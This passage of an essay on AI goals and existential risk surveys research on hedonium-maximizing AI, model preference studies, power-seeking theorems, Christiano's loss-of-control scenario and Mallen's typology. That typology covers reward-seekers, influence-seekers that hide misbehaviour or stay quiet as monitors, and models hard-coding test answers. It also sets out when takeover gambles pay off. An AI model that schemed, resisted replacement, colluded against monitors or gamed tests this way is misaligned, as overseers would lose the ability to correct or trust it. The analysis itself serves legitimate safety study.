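The builder would need control over the training of a very powerful system, and a way to score pleasure. Scoring is difficult because rewarding pleasure itself, and not just reports of it, would require a reliable theory of which physical systems feel anything and how much. Training would also have to instil the goal accurately, and correct scores alone did not achieve this in CoinRun.

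The builder could avoid some of these problems by giving an order instead. Amodei considers highly capable AIs that, like mercenaries, simply follow instructions. If someone told such a system to make hedonium, hedonium would be that person's final goal, and the system would pursue it only because it was told to. The system would still have to decide what counts as pleasure.

How likely this is depends mostly on how many people want hedonium enough to kill for it, how many of them could train or command a powerful system, and whether anyone would stop them. Experiments on inductive bias or reward-seeking can't measure these factors. Interest in the idea is also poor evidence that someone wants to carry it out. Shulman, for example, was estimating the value of a colonized galaxy, and Bostrom's compromise was a way of keeping people alive.

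Access to powerful AI could matter more than the number of enthusiasts. Amodei argues that few people who are able to make biological weapons want to kill at random, and that AI could give that ability to people who do. Similarly, if AI systems could train powerful successors for anyone who asked, even a few enthusiasts could obtain one that pursues hedonium. Developers could reduce this risk with ordinary security and refusals, but those measures wouldn't prevent the goal from arising by accident.

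### What models choose when asked

If current models had absorbed a wish for hedonium from text or moral reasoning, it might affect what they say they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented each pair in both orders to control for any tendency to pick the first option.

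They then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. The utility varies randomly around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the expression in brackets is 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. When one set of numbers also predicts choices that the researchers held back, the preferences are coherent.

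More capable models had more coherent preferences. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. More capable models also had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models were trained on much the same text.

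Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to changes in their values, but tended to be strongly averse to gaining power by force. None of the values Mazeika and colleagues single out resembles a wish to fill the universe with pleasure or paperclips.

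Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's utility for N units of something often fits the curve a ln N + b, where a and b are constants. This counts slightly against a hidden pleasure maximizer. On this curve, going from 10 lives saved to 20 adds as much utility as going from one million to two million, whereas a utilitarian who simply added up welfare would value the second step 100,000 times as much. But the utilities are inferred from how consistently a model chooses, so the curve may partly reflect difficulty in comparing large numbers.

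Later research has partly confirmed that models' preferences are coherent. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that this coherence survives translation into seven languages and changes in phrasing, whereas models' answers to ordinary questionnaires shift easily. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found the same link between coherence and capability when models chose between realistic tasks, but it also cites Yamin and colleagues, who found only moderate coherence in models' actual choices.

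### Whether the preferences drive behaviour

A model could rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by offering models outcomes that matched their stated preferences. They first measured the preferences of seven models over countries, religions, animal species and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices.

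Each model then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. It was told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won. The model had earlier ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of AI judges compared the results without knowing which version had produced them.

| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won |
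|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a great effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models didn't work harder for the outcomes they had ranked highly. The 51.2% win rate is statistically indistinguishable from 50%, which would mean no difference. The models were able to write better, since a simple plea improved their work. They also took some account of the promised outcome, since they did worse when winning would fund something harmful.

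Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor, or had learned to do their best whatever the prize. Still, this is good evidence against treating a ranking as a set of goals. The "utilities" in *Utility Engineering* may partly describe how models answer a particular kind of question. A model that chose hedonium over human civilization in such a test might likewise do nothing to create hedonium.

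But preferences do sometimes affect behaviour in surprising places. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's unfinished message offering one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water as harmfully as possible. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was completing the user's words rather than its own. The network had no such bias before its later training. Anthropic wanted the model to have this preference, but the example suggests that an unintended preference could also appear where developers weren't looking.

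Researchers could test specifically for a preference for hedonium by asking models to choose between a world of flourishing people and worlds with ever larger amounts of pleasure and no people. They could then give a model that chose the pleasure a real task, such as allocating a research budget, and see whether it moved money towards that outcome. This would catch a model that had adopted the goal from philosophy and was open about it, but a schemer would choose the people and spend the budget as instructed.

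## What the kind of goal changes about the danger

Researchers may never be sure whether a powerful model secretly wants hedonium. This uncertainty would matter less if a system's goal made little difference to how dangerous it was. Many people who worry about AI think the goal makes little difference, because they treat paperclips as a stand-in for any goal a machine could pursue without end.

### Whether the argument needs a strange goal

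Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines Carlsmith's version of the argument for existential risk. It makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
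4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

None of these claims requires an exotic goal. The fourth relies on instrumental convergence, which an ordinary proxy can lead to if it is open-ended. A coding model that wanted to pass as many tests as possible, forever, could always use more computers and would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

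An agent can have a reason to seek power without seeking it at any cost. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The argument therefore has to show that many agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity, not just that power is useful or that many agents will pursue it.

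The argument that an AI system would try to take over is easier to defend if the system has an exotic goal. A system that wants only hedonium has, by definition, nothing else to weigh against taking over. A coding model that wants to pass tests may also want to be honest and leave people alone. The argument doesn't require an exotic goal, but without one, its proponents have to explain why the model's other goals wouldn't restrain it.

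### How severe are the known failures?

Thorstad expects most AI agents to be misaligned to some degree. For example, an agent might care slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. For the misalignment to be catastrophic, the agent would have to care far too little about the harm of disempowering people, or care so much about something else that getting it would outweigh that harm.

Thorstad argues that known failures are much milder than this. The agent that hoarded keys was a very simple system, and he thinks a model trained on text about nearly everything people know is unlikely to make the same mistake. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

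GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence about what a powerful system would do, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were breaking the rules and carried on. Past failures were also mild partly because the systems could do little. An agent in a maze of keys and chests, for example, cannot disempower anyone. Still, a record of mild failures is not direct evidence that later ones will be catastrophic, so anyone who expects catastrophe needs a further argument.

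### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to supply that argument with mathematics. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 model by Alexander Turner, who later wrote the essay on why reward is not the optimization target, and his colleagues. An agent moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. The power of a state s is

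Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, after discounting by γ, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) makes power depend only on what the agent can still reach, and the factor in front stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

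Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with three states and move freely between them. Each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. The shutdown state then has a power of 0.5, the average value of one such number, while the room has a power of 0.75, the average value of the highest of three.

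Turner and colleagues prove a more general result by taking a set of rewards and shuffling them among the states. If one state offers a copy of every option that another offers, it has more power than the other in at least as many shufflings as it has less. In the example, the best of the four states is in the room in three quarters of the shufflings, so a very patient agent prefers the room in those. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents will tend to avoid shutdown.

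Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. Power in this model means being in a good position to get what one wants, which would also help an agent that wants to save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents will also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say little to support this. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

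His next objection is that developers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there, so the problem has an easy solution. Someone could reply that a clever agent would see that all these states are much the same, but then the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number. Counting goals had the same problem, because the result depended on how we separated them.

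Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling their values. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Including blackmail and murder among his options adds many more ways to shuffle the values so that he does something terrible, but it doesn't make him any more likely to do it.

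This last objection is particularly strong for models that pursue proxies, because training doesn't assign values at random. But Thorstad goes further and suggests that a superintelligence with imperfect moral learning would still reliably conclude that its own shutdown is better than disempowering humanity. Even if it reached that conclusion, the conclusion might not motivate it, as with Häggström's machine whose only goal is to win at Go.

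### A more careful defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that earlier theorems didn't settle the question, but thinks the idea behind them contains some truth. He considers an agent that faces a series of choices and some chance events before reaching a final outcome. Each plan gives the agent a "lottery", a probability for every possible outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

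Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by giving each outcome a random utility. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no set of values is ruled out, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by probability.

Suppose the only possible outcomes are paperclips, hedonium and human flourishing. In position A, an agent can divide the probability among them however it likes, as long as each gets at least 10%. In position B, each must get at least 20%. An agent that wants hedonium can make it 80% likely in A but only 60% likely in B, so it prefers A. An agent that wants paperclips or flourishing prefers A for the same reason.

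Tarsney proves four results about a random agent that has to choose between two positions:

| How the lotteries in A compare with those in B | How often the agent chooses A |
|---|---|
| A offers everything in B and more | more than half the time |
| Everything in B lies strictly inside the range of A | with probability 1 |
| A offers everything in B and more, once we swap some outcomes | at least half the time |
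| Everything in B lies strictly inside the range of A, once we swap some outcomes | more than half the time |

Swapping outcomes lets us compare, for example, control over paperclips with similar control over staples. The results also support the idea that most agents would want to survive. A surviving agent could usually do nothing and get roughly the same lottery over outcomes as the single one it would be left with if destroyed.

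Real choices seldom fit the table, because each option tends to open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible position by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it give any one outcome a 25% chance, leaving the others with about 8.3% each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than about 0.92. An agent that cares only about getting one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it 0.25 rather than about 0.11.

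Tarsney distinguishes agents that are easy to please from those that are hard to please. A hedonium maximizer is very hard to please, because nearly every future that people would choose contains almost no hedonium. A model whose goal is to pass its tests, by contrast, may already be achieving most of that goal.

This affects how willing each system would be to gamble on a takeover. Say a successful takeover is worth 1 to a system and a failed one is worth 0. If leaving people in charge is worth 0.9, the system should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If leaving them in charge is worth 0.01, a chance just over 1% is enough.

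Being easy to please offers less protection as the chance of success rises. Tarsney finds that his results are most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximizes expected utility can have no better position than this, whatever its goal. The results are less useful for predicting behaviour in a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and none can hope to control everything.

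Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. They might be averse to seeking power, or want things that people would be glad for them to have. Gaining power also doesn't always take it from others. If everyone in a group of friends ordering pizza would accept any suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney's results explain why many goals could lead to a struggle for power, but not how often training produces such goals.

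### Losing control through ordinary targets

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an early alternative to the story of a single machine that takes over. He started from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whatever works. Trial and error helps much less if the goal is for Bob to work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants.

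Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for achieving anything measurable. In Christiano's story, companies that pursue profit end up manipulating their customers, and police forces make people feel safe by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. People correct these targets for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to understand, so they have to correct it by trial and error, which also optimizes for something easy to measure.

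There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people get richer for a time. Any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is going.

This part of the story avoids Thorstad's main objection because no single AI has to want to disempower humanity. Many systems with limited proxies could do it together. But the story assumes that people fail to correct those proxies fast enough, even with AI systems to help them. Christiano's examples show how this could happen, but not how likely it is.

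In the other part, training produces some systems that seek influence, which score well for the same reason schemers do. Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen. He finds the counting argument somewhat persuasive, but notes that training changes a model gradually, so the model might learn roughly the intended goal before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. Once influence-seekers exist, giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice rewards the influence-seekers for seeming nice.

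Influence-seeking AI systems behave well as long as people could recover from a widespread failure of automated systems. Then a war or a serious cyberattack causes some of those systems to fail, which sets off further failures. The influence-seekers now have more to gain from controlling what comes afterwards than from continuing to behave well. A commenter warned that readers could mistake this scenario for a nonviolent one. If every effective army is automated, AI systems that turn against people could also control most of the world's military force.

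Neither part of the story involves hedonium, although some of the influence-seekers could want it. Christiano doubts that there is a clear distinction between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that has stopped pursuing the proxy.

### Four kinds of system compared

The type of goal still affects how a system becomes dangerous and whether people foresee the danger. The table compares pure cases. The influence-seeker in it is the narrower kind Mallen described, whose goal is to be the model that does the work after deployment.

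| | Exotic maximizer | Reward-seeker | Pursuer of task-bound proxies | Influence-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | the whole future | the current episode | the current task | deployment, perhaps longer |
| Appetite for resources | unlimited | whatever secures the score | usually small | enough to stay in use, but could grow |
| Reason to hide | strong | limited | little | strong |
| Cheap to satisfy? | no | often | usually | sometimes |
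| Visible failures | few before it acts | many at first | many | few |

An exotic maximizer that wants hedonium values it as much in a billion years as today, and can always make more of it with more matter. Like other schemers, it has reasons to hide its goal, but it might accept a bargain. If it values hedonium in proportion to the amount, it would prefer a guaranteed 2% of all resources to a 1% chance of taking everything. But 2% of all resources is an enormous amount for people to give up, and the AI would have to trust them to hand it over.

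How dangerous a reward-seeker is depends a lot on what counts as an episode. Mallen, of Redwood Research, defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, and those actions may be spread over several transcripts. An episode that lasts an hour leaves little time for a takeover. If the model regards a whole deployment as one episode, seizing control of its grader by force becomes a more plausible way to get a high score.

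A reward-seeker has a reason to hide cheating from the grader, but little reason to hide it from developers after the episode. If developers assign one copy of the model to monitor another, the monitor will probably report misbehaviour, because it seeks its own reward and gains nothing by protecting the other copy. Developers can also keep some high-quality grading out of training and use it to check for cheating. They can easily satisfy the model by giving it high scores, but if it gets full marks without doing useful work, it has no reason to do any.

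An AI that pursues proxies tied to its current task might hard-code the answers to faulty tests or confidently claim that it has checked everything. Mallen suspects that such models are less dangerous because they are less ambitious and may not act coherently in unusual situations. They have no long-term plan to conceal, so their failures tend to recur where people can see them, unless the failure is making bad work look good. Passing the tests is usually enough to meet their goal. The Hugging Face attack is an important exception to the entry on resources.

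An influence-seeker avoids detection because developers would replace it. As a monitor, it might keep quiet about another copy's misbehaviour in case reporting it led developers to withdraw the model. Once its place in the current deployment is secure, a small concern about later influence may matter more, and total power would ensure that nobody could ever replace it. Some influence-seekers might admit what they are in exchange for a modest role, such as helping to review code. Mallen also suggests a "retirement package" that would let a model do what it likes with its weights in an isolated data centre. But the developers would still need a useful model, and the next one might not accept the offer.

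These differences affect which systems survive, because training a model until its visible misbehaviour stops may only select for systems whose misbehaviour is harder to spot. Mallen describes developers who must choose between deploying a visibly misaligned model, training harder against the warning signs and losing the race to a competitor. Visible failures therefore make people safer only if developers find out what causes them.

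Mallen expects real models to have mixed motives. A reward-seeker with a slight wish for long-term power would probably still grab the reward in an honest test, so developers could notice it. But the model might sabotage their work when doing so wouldn't reduce its reward and they were unlikely to catch it.

### What the outcome would be worth

If people lost control, the AI's goal would still affect how good the future was. A hedonistic utilitarian, for example, would see a universe full of hedonium as close to the best possible outcome.

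*Hedonium is AI alignment* argues for aiming at hedonium because the better people understand it, the more they will realize that it fits what they already want. The argument doesn't appeal to objective moral facts. One of the essay's images is a universe tiled with devices that simulate an enlightened monk at peak bliss. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* is also sympathetic to hedonium, but holds that for the foreseeable future even strict utilitarians should work towards varying degrees of intelligent happiness that still respond to information, rather than uniform pleasure.

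Many people would find this future horrifying. An old objection to hedonism is that it is a philosophy fit for swine, because it treats simple pleasures as no worse in kind than those of friendship or understanding (Dietz, 2021). The most efficient way to make pleasure might be to replay a single moment, such as a butterfly sipping nectar, trillions of times. Nobody in that universe would learn anything, make plans or know anyone else. If we think something valuable would be missing, we don't believe that only pleasure matters. A committed hedonist can reply that we have trouble imagining how good such an experience would be.

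Negative utilitarians count only suffering, so they would see hedonium as no better than empty space. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* discusses a choice between two outcomes. In one, everyone has a century of bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person is tortured for a century while everyone else feels nothing good or bad. If there are enough people, negative utilitarianism favours the torture, because the pinpricks add up to more suffering and the bliss counts for nothing.

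Hedonium would also be worthless to a hedonist if it felt nothing. An AI with a mistaken theory of consciousness could fill the universe with machines that carry out the computations it associates with pleasure but feel nothing.

Paperclips have almost no value on any common ethical view, but the AI that makes them might matter morally. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* imagines a civilization of conscious paperclip maximizers that enjoy their work. People also get satisfaction from arbitrary things, such as luxury watches, and the essay argues that there is no reason to count an AI's satisfaction for less. Some utilitarians value satisfied preferences rather than pleasure, and on their view the paperclip maximizers might matter even if they felt nothing.

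The essay also argues that it is unclear whether aligning AI with human preferences makes the future better for someone who wants the greatest total well-being. Few people are utilitarians, and an aligned AI might mostly produce goods for its owners. Unaligned AIs trained on human text might also care about conscious experience. The essay agrees that alignment is clearly good for people alive today, since they don't want to die.

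Christiano, whom the essay quotes, is less hopeful about what such AIs would do. He argues that people who expect to be proud of their AI descendants are comparing them to children, but that comparing them to companies would be just as accurate. We could equally imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing its equivalent of profit.

Others take an intermediate view. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman asked whether a future under misaligned AI would have almost no value. One reply was that it would be considerably better than a future in which nobody ever made much use of distant galaxies, but probably somewhat worse than one in which no civilization from Earth spread into space, because aliens might then use those galaxies.

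Even someone who hopes for hedonium has a reason to want people to stay in control for now. People could study consciousness first and build hedonium later if it still seemed worthwhile, but they could not undo a mistaken conversion of the universe. A hedonist might object, probably correctly, that most people would never agree to build it. This makes the choice harder, because the hedonist has to weigh a future with much less pleasure than possible against the risk of one with none.
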